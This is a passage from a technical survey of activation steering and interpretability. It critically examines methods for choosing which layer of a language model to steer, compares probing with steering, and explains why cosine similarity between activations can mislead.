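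score = total length of the N − 1 lines in the tree

In topology, the tree's length is called the total zero-dimensional persistence of the points. If a ball grows around every point, separate clumps merge, and the distances at which they merge are the lengths of the tree's lines. In the toy case, the difference vectors (1, 3), (0, 3) and (−1, 3) lie in a row, 1 apart, so the tree has a length of 2. The real method standardises the activations first.

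Moving all the points by the same amount doesn't change the length of the tree. If we subtracted the steering vector from every difference vector, the average difference would be zero, leaving nothing to steer with, but the score would be the same. The separation between the classes affects the score only through the standardising step. A larger gap increases the overall standard deviation of each coordinate, so dividing by it shortens every line. A layer can therefore rank lower just because its classes are further apart. Dividing by the standard deviation within the classes would avoid this, but Nguyen and colleagues leave that comparison for future work.

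Their theorem shows that separation and tree length can disagree completely. Take one layer, keep the class means fixed, and multiply every activation's distance from its class mean by σ. The separation along the steering direction becomes

D(σ) = B / (B + σ²W)

where B and W are the variances between and within the classes along that direction when σ is 1. The tree becomes σ times as long. As σ increases, D always falls and the tree length always rises. If B and W are equal, doubling σ cuts D from 0.5 to 0.2 and doubles the tree.

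The theorem covers one kind of change at a single layer, with the standardising factors held fixed. Real layers also differ in their class means and in the directions of their variation, so the two scores sometimes choose the same layer. The theorem shows that the scores can disagree, but not which one is right. The paper gives no strong argument that steering should work better where pairs vary more, and greater variation seems to make the average a worse summary of each pair.

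A possible explanation is that the tree length partly measures depth. In the paper's example of conscientiousness on Llama-3-8B, the difference vectors formed two groups, one for pairs where the matching answer was "Yes" and one for pairs where it was "No". At layer 0 each group was almost a single point, because the activations there reflect little more than the answer word. Both groups spread out at later layers, so the tree grew. The score therefore rules out the earliest layers, where steering does little anyway.

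### Yes-or-no questions and the two scores

The answer words also affect directional agreement. Nguyen and colleagues model each difference vector as a behaviour part plus or minus a fixed vector t, with the sign depending on whether "Yes" or "No" is the matching answer. If the two answers are equally common, t cancels in the average and doesn't affect the steering vector, but it still changes the cosines.

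Suppose the shared behaviour direction has a squared length of 1, the answer-word direction t has a squared length of 4, and the part specific to each pair has a squared length of 5, all perpendicular. Two pairs with the same matching answer have a cosine of (1 + 4)/10 = 0.5, and two with different answers have a cosine of (1 − 4)/10 = −0.3, so the average is about 0.1. Without t, the average would be 1/6, or 0.17, although the steering vector would be the same. The agreement score therefore underrates layers where the answer words are prominent.

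To correct for this, we can estimate t as half the difference between the average difference vector for "Yes" pairs and the one for "No" pairs, then remove that direction from every difference vector before taking cosines. Nguyen and colleagues did this to check their own scores. In the task they show in detail, the five layers with the longest trees stayed the same. Removing t generally did not bring the rankings from LayerNavigator and TopoSteer closer together.

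The tree is less sensitive to the answer words because only one of its lines has to cross between the groups. The paper recommends reporting that line's share of the total length, called the bridge share. A large bridge share means the score may come mainly from a gap between two groups or from a single outlier.

### What the comparison of selectors shows

Nguyen and colleagues compared the selectors on six traits in 15 settings, which combined five models with steering one, two or three layers at once. They always used a steering strength of 1. The random selector drew its layers from the middle third of the network. They tested two versions of TopoSteer, a plain one and one that scales every difference vector to length 1 before building the tree.

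The table averages the published results over the 15 settings, and again without Qwen2.5-3B.

| Layers chosen by | Average probability | Without Qwen2.5-3B | Settings ahead of random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% | 78.1% | – |
| Random, middle third | 77.5% | 81.2% | – |
| Separation alone | 77.1% | 81.6% | 5 of 15 |
| LayerNavigator | 78.8% | 82.3% | 13 of 15 |
| TopoSteer, plain | 78.9% | 83.1% | 12 of 15 |
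| TopoSteer, unit length | 81.5% | 82.8% | 13 of 15 |

Choosing a layer by separation alone did worse than choosing random middle layers in 10 of the 15 settings. d′ may predict which behaviours can be steered reliably, as in Braun's test, but here it was a poor way to choose the layer.

In the paper's headline result, the unit-length version of TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 settings, tied in one and lost in four. If the 14 settings without a tie were independent coin flips, ten or more wins would happen about 9% of the time, but they aren't independent, because the same models and traits appear at all three layer counts. The plain version, which the theorem describes, won seven, tied one and lost seven, and its average was almost the same as LayerNavigator's.

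Some of the wins are also too small to interpret. On Qwen2.5-3B, two selectors sometimes chose the same single layer for the same trait, yet their published probabilities differed by up to 0.4 points. Averaging over six traits reduces this noise, but the plain version's lead with one layer on Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.24 points.

Most of the unit-length version's lead comes from Qwen2.5-3B, where it reached 71.8%, 77.6% and 79.7% with one, two and three layers, compared with 64.3%, 64.2% and 66.2% for LayerNavigator. With one layer, the unit-length version picked this model's last layer for all six traits, so a rule that always steers there would have done equally well. Without this model, the unit-length version's lead over LayerNavigator falls from 2.7 points to 0.5, and the plain version scores slightly higher than the unit-length version.

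The gain at the last layer may also be less meaningful than it looks. If the vector is added after the last layer, it shifts the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits by the same amount for every question, apart from a rescaling. This can raise the average probability of the matching answer by correcting an overall bias towards "Yes" or "No", without changing how the model processes the questions. Separate results for "Yes" and "No" questions would show whether this happened.

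The unit-length version also discards the lengths of the difference vectors, which were the original reason for using a tree. The distance between two vectors of length 1 is √(2 − 2cos), so if all 700 difference vectors had a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the tree would be 699 long. With a cosine of 0.1, it would be about 938. So the unit-length score is high where the pairs agree least in direction, at least among pairs with the same matching answer, while *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* searches the layers where they agree most.

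Both can be useful if they are tested on different things. One study measured answers to yes-or-no questions at a fixed steering strength, and the other graded free text and searched for the best strength at each layer. The disagreement suggests trying both ends of the ranking for a new kind of test, since a rule that works for answer words may not work for free text.

The researchers also tried many other topological scores, distance measures and numbers of layers. The best combination for each model and trait matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, by 4.0 points on average, but they picked these combinations using the test results, and no single score was best everywhere. A method that steers at each layer on labelled validation questions, then chooses layers separately for each input, averaged 81.25%, against 78.90% for plain TopoSteer. The complete evaluation took 15.9 minutes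 for this method and 8.4 for TopoSteer, so avoiding trial steering runs saves only a modest amount of time when the answers are a short yes or no.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding steered layers one at a time, recomputing the vectors and scores after each addition to account for how steering earlier layers changes the activations at later ones. On average, this did no better than choosing all the layers from the unsteered model.

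All of these scores come from one set of contrast pairs, so redrawing the pairs at random is a useful check on whether the same layers still score highest. Even if the ranking is stable, the best layer may differ on other prompts. In experiments published in 2026, perturbing the text shifted the best layer by up to 17 positions.

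## Testing the choice by steering, and why the best layer to probe may differ

The scores in the previous section are meant to predict where steering will work without any steering. To test the predictions, a researcher steers at several layers and measures how much the behaviour changes. The same test shows whether the best layer to probe is also a good layer to steer, which many researchers assume when they pick a steering layer by probe accuracy. The best layers for probing and steering sometimes match and are sometimes far apart, although the largest published gap looks much less dramatic on inspection.

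### A causal layer sweep

A sweep doesn't have to cover every layer and strength. This version suits a 32-layer model:

1. Split the prompts into three sets. Build the steering vectors from one set, compare layers on another, and save the last for a final test.
2. Pick eight evenly spaced layers, including the last, and scale each layer's steering vector to length 1. Call the result v̂.
3. Steer at each layer with three strengths α, using h → h + α‖h‖v̂.
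4. Repeat every run with a random direction in place of v̂.
5. Measure fluency, and drop any setting that falls below a limit set beforehand.
6. Compare the layers at their best remaining strengths, then try the neighbours of the best one or two.
7. Run the winning setting once on the saved prompts, alongside at least 20 random directions.

With 60 prompts, steps 3 and 4 take 2,880 answers.

The factor ‖h‖ makes the push the same fraction of the activation's length at every layer. Wang and colleagues, in the emotion study used for the whitening example, mostly used α = 0.12, a push 12% as long as the activation. A push of fixed length would be relatively weaker at later layers, where activations are usually longer. If activations have length 50 at layer 5 and 250 at layer 25, a vector of length 20 is a 40% push at layer 5 and an 8% push at layer 25. Scaling still doesn't make layers fully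 comparable, so each layer needs testing at several strengths. For example, if activations have length 100 and the class means are only 3 apart, α = 0.12 moves an activation four times the distance between the classes.

Steering with a random direction measures how much of the change comes from disturbing the network at all. One random direction per setting is enough for a rough comparison of layers, but not for a final claim. By the p-value formula for shuffled labels, a larger effect than all of 5 random directions gives p = 0.17, and a larger effect than all of 20 gives p = 0.05. A stricter control splits the contrast inputs into two random groups and uses the difference between their mean activations, scaled to the same length. This vector lies along directions in which activations vary, whereas a purely random one mostly doesn't.

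Controls need more care when the intervention removes a direction instead of adding one. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, therefore also tested control directions that remove as much of the activation as the real one does. Removing the real direction at eight early layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, hurt spatial tasks 15.2 percentage points more than logic tasks. The same difference averaged −1.9 points for the matched controls.

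Fluency can be measured by a language model's rating or by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives each token. Higher perplexity means worse predictions. Steering Qwen2.5-Omni-7B towards joy raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.62 to 8.39, which Wang and colleagues consider moderate. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 16% to 18%, but this is a weak check for damage because the model had little accuracy to lose.

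The measure of behaviour also needs checking. The average gain in joy was 0.549 with a small emotion classifier on 30 prompts, but 0.246 with GPT-5.5 on 150 prompts. For anger, the gains were 0.166 with the classifier and 0.024 with GPT-5.5. The prompts differ, so the graders may not account for the whole gap, but a researcher who used only the classifier could easily have picked a layer for anger that hardly works.

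Finally, the saved prompts should vary in wording as well as content. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steering vectors often carry over to new kinds of prompts, but that reasonable changes to the prompt made them fail for several concepts.

### Reading and steering emotion in three models

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two choices in a September 2026 study of three omni-modal models, which take text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27, they steered at every layer towards joy, anger and sadness. They used two steering strengths, 20 prompts and five random seeds, which gave 16,800 answers in total. Steering did almost nothing at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27 and worked best in between. The best single layer was 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for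 sadness.

The table shows the peaks for all three models, averaged over emotions. Depth runs from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

| Model | Layers | Best layer to probe (depth) | Best layer to steer (depth) | Correlation between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

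Before the experiment, the researchers decided to count reading and steering as dissociated if their correlation across layers was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. The peaks were 7, 10 and 9 layers apart in the three models, so all three met the distance criterion, but none had a correlation below 0.30. Layers that read emotion better also tended to steer somewhat better, so probe accuracy gave some information about where to steer but was a poor way to pick a single layer.

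The probe curve for Qwen is also nearly flat near its peak, so much of the seven-layer gap comes from choosing the layer with the exact maximum. The curve shows how accurately probes trained on audio or images classify text. Accuracy peaks at about 0.56, where guessing would give 0.20, and has already reached 95% of that peak by layer 20. The remaining gain of about 0.03 is smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.04 with 125 test texts. A researcher who took the earliest layer within one standard error of the best would therefore have chosen layer 20 or an earlier one, close to where steering works best.

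### What the 26-fold gap compares

The number that Wang and colleagues emphasise most is a 26-fold difference in steering effect. It comes from these results for joy in Qwen2.5-Omni, all at α = 0.12 on the same 30 prompts:

| Layers steered | Gain in joy | 95% interval | Gain with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 alone | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
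| 27 alone | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

Steering the four layers together had about 26 times the effect of steering layer 27 alone (0.549 versus 0.021). But this comparison changes both the number of layers and their position, and steering four layers applies a 12% push four times. Layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of layer 27, and the four layers together had 3.6 times the effect of layer 18.

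Wang and colleagues conclude that position accounts for most of the gap. The ratios support this only because the effect at layer 27 is so close to zero that dividing by it gives large numbers. If the true effect there were 0.05, well inside its interval, the 26-fold gap would be 11-fold. In absolute terms, moving from layer 27 to layer 18 added 0.13, and steering four layers instead of one added another 0.40, which is three quarters of the total increase (two thirds after subtracting the random-direction results). Steering layer 18 alone with a stronger push, or four late layers together, would help separate the effect of position from that of total push.

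Steering at layer 27 did no better than steering in a random direction, and the last few layers also had little effect in the full sweep, so the advice not to steer at layer 27 in this model seems sound. The evidence that layer 18 works on its own is weaker, since its interval just includes zero. Thirty prompts are enough to detect a strong effect but too few to rank neighbouring layers. The interval extends about 0.16 either side, and halving it would take about 120 prompts because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts.

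### The shared band of depth

The best steering layers in the three models lie between 0.48 and 0.74 of the way up the network, while the best probing layers range from 0.29 to 1.00. Wang and colleagues recommend the middle-to-late steering band as a rule for other models. In a 32-layer network, this band covers layers 15 to 23.

Three models are not much evidence for a general rule. If the best steering layers fell at random depths, three of them would land this close together about one time in six. One of the three points, the peak at layer 19 in MiniCPM-o, is also doubtful because steering may hardly work in that model. When Wang and colleagues steered it at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 together, joy rose by only 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122.

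Other experiments found good layers outside the band, such as the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in TOPOSTEER's yes-or-no test. A sweep can reasonably put more of its grid points inside the band, but it still needs some outside it.

### Where probing and steering do agree

In other models, the link between probing and steering varies even within one study. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, studied speech recognition models, which make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. They steered activations from a group with more errors towards a group with fewer and measured the change in word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

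For speakers' sex in the model Whisper, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and its steering benefit was 0.004. The best layer to probe was 9 and the best to steer was 23. Using probe weights as the steering vector gave a correlation of −0.29, not significantly different from zero. For speakers' age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layer to probe was 13 and the best to steer was 12.

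The size of the error gap may explain part of this contrast. In Whisper, the error rates of men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points, so steering had little to fix, and which layer came out best may be mostly noise. In HuBERT, the gap between teenagers and people in their forties was 9.87 points. Even there, the gains were small. None of the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues selected and reran lowered the error rate by more than 0.7 points.

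In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) also found that a layer chosen by probing worked for steering. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. They chose layer 9 because probes predicted the ratings about as well there as anywhere, and adding a difference in means at that layer alone changed the ratings as intended. They did not compare this with steering at other layers, so another layer may have worked better.

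Zhang and colleagues also found agreement in Chameleon-7B, though they removed a direction instead of adding one. A probe along that direction peaked at the layer where removing it had the largest effect. The direction was the difference between the average text token and the average image token, and all the test questions were plain text. Removing it at layer 5 cut accuracy on a task about following directions on a grid by 27.6 points but raised accuracy on logic expressions by 5.6 points. Removing it at layer 20 hardly changed accuracy on the grid task. The 27.6-point drop calls for some caution because the model started at about 41% on a task with two possible answers, and falling so far below chance suggests that many of its answers had become unusable.

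Their results are less useful for choosing where to add a vector. Adding the same amount of the direction to every token did not reliably restore the lost accuracy, so steering may not help at a layer where removing the direction lowers accuracy.

### Why the best layers can differ

**The network may not use the information a probe finds.** In BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, a probe along one direction from the image-understanding pathway was 73% accurate, yet removing that direction had no specific effect on spatial reasoning. Removing the corresponding direction from the image-generation pathway lowered scores on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on the logic controls. A researcher can check for this problem at a given layer by removing the probe's direction and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

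**Later layers may undo the change.** In the speech model Wav2Vec2, Bourrel and colleagues steered male speakers' activations at layer 4 along a probe's direction for female speakers. At the next layer, another probe classified 99.87% of the clips as female, up from 8.09% without steering. By the final layer the share was 40.56%, almost the same as the 39.67% without steering. Steering also raised the word error rate slightly. Probing the later layers takes little compute and shows where an effect disappears.

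Bigelow and colleagues also steered Llama with probe weights and saw the same fading. When they steered at one layer, the effect vanished within a few layers and the ratings did not change. The effect lasted until the output when they steered at layers 7 to 14 together. Steering with a difference in means did work at a single layer, so the fading depended on the vector as well as the layer. Probe weights can point in a direction along which activations rarely move, as in the toy case, and the later layers may correct such a change more readily.

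The effect of a steering vector can also fade even if later layers don't counteract it, because the activations in the residual stream grow longer. A vector that is 12% as long as the activation at layer 10 is only 4% as long once the activation has tripled in length. Steering at several layers offsets this, which may explain part of the gain from steering at four layers in Qwen2.5-Omni.

Even a lasting change may not be useful. In Whisper, steering raised the share of male clips that a probe classified as female from 5% to 97% at the final layer, but the word error rate fell by only 0.24 points.

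**The output may already be settled at later layers.** Wang and colleagues tested this with the logit lens, which multiplies an earlier layer's activation by the model's output matrix, as the final step does, to give every token a raw score, or logit. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion ranked around 10,000th in the vocabulary until layer 22, then jumped to the top two at layer 23. They place the steering peak at layer 19, before the probe curve levels off at layer 20, and suggest that steering works best once the emotion is present but before the output word is settled.

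This order is not robust, because elsewhere in the same study steering peaks at layer 18 or layer 20 depending on the strength, and a peak at layer 20 would coincide with the point where the probe curve levels off. Late activations can still influence the output, since a vector added after the last layer changes the logits directly. The more likely explanation is that the direction that separates joyful from neutral inputs at layer 27 does not raise the logits of the words that would make an answer joyful.

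Timing matters similarly in diffusion language models, which start from corrupted text and refine all its words over many steps. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found in *Steering Without Breaking* that one such model, MDLM, had done half its work on a text's topic after 2% of the steps, but took 23% to do half its work on sentiment. Steering each attribute mainly while it was forming gave a better balance of control and text quality than steering equally at every step.

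Wang and colleagues tried to combine readability and remaining depth in one formula:

steering effect at layer l ∝ max(0, a − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

where a is probe accuracy at layer l, L is the number of the last layer, and θ and τ are constants. The formula favours layers where probes already work but plenty of the network remains. It gave the right peak for Qwen, missed by one layer for Phi-4 and missed by nine for MiniCPM-o. However, the researchers fitted both constants separately for each model, using the steering results the formula was meant to predict. Two adjustable numbers can often reproduce one peak, so the two successes are weak support.

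### Predicting from the output

The logit lens can also choose a steering layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this on prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," followed by "Thursday". The score for a layer is the share of prompts for which the lens already ranks the correct token first:

score at layer l = share of prompts whose correct token has the highest value in W · norm(hₗ)

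where W is the output matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling step. It needs no training and one ordinary run per prompt.

The score is based on the rough approximation that adding a steering vector v to an activation adds W · norm(v) to the logits. Under this approximation, steering works if the product is high for the target token. The approximation leaves out the effect of the remaining layers on the vector, so it should hold best near the end of the network.

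On Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the score was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of task and peaked between layers 23 and 25. For each way of choosing the layer, the table shows how much steering at that layer raised the probability of the target token. The logit-lens rule here excludes the last layer.

| Task | Best layer in hindsight | Logit lens | Always layer 24 | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
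| Sequences | +0.350 | +0.350 | +0.350 | +0.004 |
| Word changes | +0.244 | +0.243 | +0.243 | – |
| Analogies | +0.149 | +0.149 | +0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | +0.130 | +0.130 | +0.120 | +0.113 |
| Geography | +0.084 | +0.084 | +0.066 | +0.034 |

The logit lens found nearly the best layer every time, but its advantage over a simple rule is small on this model. Always steering at the second-to-last layer achieved 97% of the lens's total effect. The lens also did worse on geography when Billa stopped excluding the last layer. It then selected layer 25, where steering had almost no effect.

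The comparison is not quite fair to the probes, which appear to fail badly, especially on sequences. Their accuracy was above 93% at every layer, which Billa explains by the ease of separating two groups in 2,304 dimensions. That alone would not produce high accuracy on held-out examples. A simpler explanation is that the groups were very unequal. The steering vector for sequences came from 10 prompts with the target answer and 423 without it. If the probe used the same groups, always guessing "not the target" would be 97.7% accurate. Ranking layers by AUROC on balanced groups would have been a better test.

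The tuned lens, which adds a trained adjustment for each layer, can detect answers two to five layers earlier than the plain lens, but it was worse for choosing steering layers. The layers chosen with it gave 100% of the best possible steering effect on geography, but only 88%, 47%, 8% and −2% on the other four tasks. Billa argues that the plain lens works better because it decodes activations the way the model's final step does.

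The score is also meant to show whether a concept can be steered at all. Across 24 pairs of opposing answers, such as "metal" and "wood", its highest value over layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the largest steering effect on Gemma-2-2B. Many pairs were near zero on both measures, which inflates the correlation. Among the 12 pairs with a score above 0.1, the correlation was 0.52, though it was 0.84 on Llama-3.1-8B. Odd and even numbers had a score of 0.27 but almost no steering effect, because the steering vector did not point towards the word "odd" in the output.

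These late layers are consistent with the peaks that Wang and colleagues found in earlier layers. When the answer is one token, a late push can raise that token's probability directly. Making a whole answer joyful probably requires more layers to process the change. The logit lens therefore suits short answers, and Billa leaves a systematic test on longer ones for future work.

### A different layer for each input

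All the methods so far pick one layer per behaviour. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) found in *Where to Steer* that the best layer also depends on the prompt. They tested 13 behaviours with multiple-choice questions on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, steering at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a line to the difference in log-probability between the two answers against steering strength. The slope is the steerability. A steerability of 1.26 means each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the target answer by e^1.26, about 3.5.

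Choosing the best layer for each question in hindsight raised average steerability by 55% on Llama and 86% on Qwen, compared with the best fixed layer. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one on Llama and 6.5 on Qwen. The steerability gains are an upper limit, because nobody knows the best layer for a new question before steering.

Gadgil and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the best layer to steer from an embedding of the prompt, a vector summarising its text.

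| Method | Steerability, Llama | Steerability, Qwen | Questions that moved the right way, Llama | Questions that moved the right way, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, fixed layer | 1.259 | 1.493 | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| One vector, predicted layer | 1.502 | 1.675 | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| Vector for each input, fixed layer | 2.098 | 1.888 | 89.9% | 87.5% |
| Vector for each input, predicted layer | 2.363 | 2.071 | 91.8% | 91.8% |

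Predicting the layer raised the steerability of a single averaged vector by 19% on Llama and 12% on Qwen, well short of the gains from choosing the best layer in hindsight. Adapting the vector to the input while keeping the layer fixed helped more, and adapting both helped most. The layer predictor kept its advantage when the researchers added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the prompts, although it was trained only on prompts without that text.

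The predictor needs a sweep over layers for every training question. With 400 questions, 32 layers and six non-zero strengths, this takes 76,800 steered runs for each behaviour on Llama. Finding a good fixed layer already requires a similar sweep, so the extra compute is mainly for the small network. Long free-text answers take far more compute per run, so a fixed layer from a coarse grid is more realistic for them.

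## What a cosine similarity shows about content

A researcher who uses cosines only to rank layers can check the ranking by probing or steering. Many papers also use cosines to support claims about meaning, which are harder to check. Two inputs with similar activations may not mean the same thing to the model. Two directions with a high cosine may represent different concepts, and two with a cosine near 0 may represent related ones. A written explanation can be wrong even if a reconstructor can turn it back into nearly the same activation. Subtracting the shared mean only partly helps with these problems.

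### Longer texts look more alike

Averaging activations over tokens makes long texts look similar whatever they are about. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, worked out the size of this effect. Let M be the squared length of the mean activation and V the variance of single tokens around it. Averaging n independent tokens leaves the mean unchanged and shrinks the variance to V/n. For two unrelated texts with n₁ and n₂ tokens, this gives

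average cosine ≈ M / √((M + V/n₁)(M + V/n₂))

If M equals V, the average cosine is 0.5 between two single tokens, 0.91 between two ten-token texts and 0.99 between two 100-token texts. Mitra and Kumar confirmed the pattern on random vectors that did not come from a model.

The formula overstates the effect for real texts because tokens in the same text share a topic and a style. Averaging cannot remove T, the part of V that all tokens in a text share, so the cosine levels off at M/(M + T).

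Earlier work had reported that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Mitra and Kumar tested this on 164 programming problems, each solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, they measured how much closer Python was to the other languages than those languages were to each other. In four code models, the ratio between the lengths of the shortest and longest programs explained 52% to 75% of the variation in this measure. Differences in program structure and the share of tokens the programs had in common explained almost no additional variation. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variation in cosines between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German.

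Length clearly affects cosine similarity, but it may not be why Python looked central. Mitra and Kumar argue that Python's short programs inflate its similarity to the other languages, but under their formula a shorter text has a lower expected cosine with every other text. If M equals V, a 50-token Python program has an expected cosine of 0.985 with a 100-token Java program, while two 100-token programs have 0.990. The formula does explain why Python looked closer on problems where all the programs had similar lengths.

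They recommend replacing cosine with CKA, which compares whole tables of dot products. In CodeLlama-7B, length and the other two factors explained 72% of the variation in cosine but 13% of the variation in CKA. But CKA needs matching tokens, so they could use only tokens that appeared in both texts, sometimes as few as three. In Mistral-7B the average CKA was 0.9997 for both language pairs, so it could hardly vary with length or anything else. A simpler remedy is to cut texts to the same number of tokens, or to compare each cosine with those of unrelated texts of the same lengths.

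Centring solves only half of the problem. After centring, unrelated texts have an average cosine of 0 at any length. Two texts with identical content, however, have an expected cosine of

T / √((T + W/n₁)(T + W/n₂))

where W is the variance of tokens within a text. If T is 0.1 and W is 0.9, this is 0.53 for two ten-token texts and 0.92 for two 100-token texts. A study that compares short sentences in one language with long ones in another could mistake this difference for a difference in meaning.

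Word frequency also affects cosines. Zhou et al. (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT activations understate how similar people judge frequent words to be, even after controlling for how many meanings a word has.

### Shared meaning across languages

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared four measures of how much multilingual models share representations across languages. It covered 21 models and used 1,012 sentences in ten languages. At the layers where sharing appeared strongest, random pairs of activations had an average cosine between 0.86 and 0.99.

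The measures gave conflicting results about which models share representations across languages. The dominance score uses enough principal components to cover 98% of the variance, models how each language's tokens are distributed in that space, and gives the fraction of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO) finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and scores how often they come from other languages. To see which measure is useful, Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks and tested it in other languages. The last column of the table shows the average accuracy.

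| Model | Dominance score | ILO | Components covering 98% | Random-pair cosine | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 3,477 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1,702 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

The random-pair cosine is 0.99 both for OPT, which was trained mostly on English, and for Qwen3, which does best in other languages. A high raw cosine between an English sentence and its Chinese translation is therefore not, by itself, evidence of shared representations across the two languages.

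XGLM and OPT have the same dominance score, although XGLM does much better in other languages. In every model with a high dominance score, two components covered 98% of the variance at the peak layer, so the score ignored everything outside a single plane. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of an activation. The probes did no better than chance within that plane but were 96% to 99% accurate in the remaining directions. Languages are therefore still separable at these layers, along directions the score ignores.

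ILO had a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy in other languages, compared with 0.84 for a measure based on single coordinates, 0.52 for the dominance score and 0.14 for CKA. Only ILO's correlation stayed significant after shuffling the accuracies within each model family (p = 0.014). The dominance score came close (p = 0.056), and 21 models from five families are too few to separate these two results clearly. But ILO's success is good evidence for cosine, because ILO is built on it. Centring changed ILO by only 0.003 on average, probably because nearest neighbours depend on the order of the cosines, not their size.

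### Rescaling the coordinates

A cosine can also depend on a choice of scale that has no effect on what a model does. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this for simple recommender systems in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* These systems learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (2, 3). The predictions are 5 and −1, and the cosine between the films is 0. If the second coordinate is doubled for both films and halved for the user, the predictions stay the same but the cosine becomes −0.6.

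If we multiply the first number of every film by 10 and divide the first number of every user by 10, the films become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the user becomes (0.2, 3). The predictions are still 5 and −1, but the cosine between the films rises from 0 to 0.98. The recommendations give no reason to prefer one cosine over the other.

In a model that multiplies two tables of vectors to make predictions, the training objective determines whether the scale of each direction in the tables is fixed. A penalty on the size of the product leaves the scales free. Steck and colleagues found that in one version of such a model, a valid choice of scales makes every pair of different items perpendicular. A separate penalty on each table fixes the scales and makes the cosines unique, though Steck and colleagues don't settle whether these cosines are the best measure of meaning. They expect similar or worse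 problems in deep networks, where the regularisation at each layer influences the scale of each direction.

How far this applies to a transformer depends on where the vectors come from. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that it applies almost directly inside an attention head. Attention depends on dot products between queries and keys, so changing the query weights and making a compensating change to the key weights leaves the model's output the same but can change the cosines between keys. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by dropping stored tokens according to the cosines between their keys. It could drop different tokens in two versions of a model with identical outputs.

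This change to queries and keys does not affect the residual stream. In models such as Llama, the residual stream also seems to be protected from stretching, because each sublayer first divides the activation by its overall size. Stretching one direction would change that size, and later weights could not generally undo the effect. They could undo a rotation or uniform scaling of all activations, but neither changes a cosine. So cosines between activations are well defined for a given model. A second training run could still produce a different geometry, and Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about more than one model needs to hold across training runs.

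Comparing a probe with a steering vector needs more care, because rescaling the activations changes the two differently. When an axis is stretched, a steering vector stretches with it because it is a displacement, while the probe's weight on that axis has to shrink to keep the probe's scores the same. In the toy case from the first section, the difference in means is (0, 3) and logistic regression found the direction (−2, 1), so their cosine is 0.45. If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10, the equivalent probe is (−0.2, 1) and the cosine rises to 0.98. If we divide it by 10 instead, the probe is (−20, 1) and the cosine falls to 0.05. The probe classifies every point the same way in all three cases.

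The table shows which changes of coordinates alter some common quantities. Yao and colleagues make a similar but longer list.

| Quantity | Shift all activations | Rotate all activations | Multiply all by one number | Stretch one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine between activations | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
| Centred cosine, or cosine between difference vectors | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
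| Length of a steering vector | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Scores of a logistic regression probe, refitted without a penalty | Same | Same | Same | Same |

### The causal inner product

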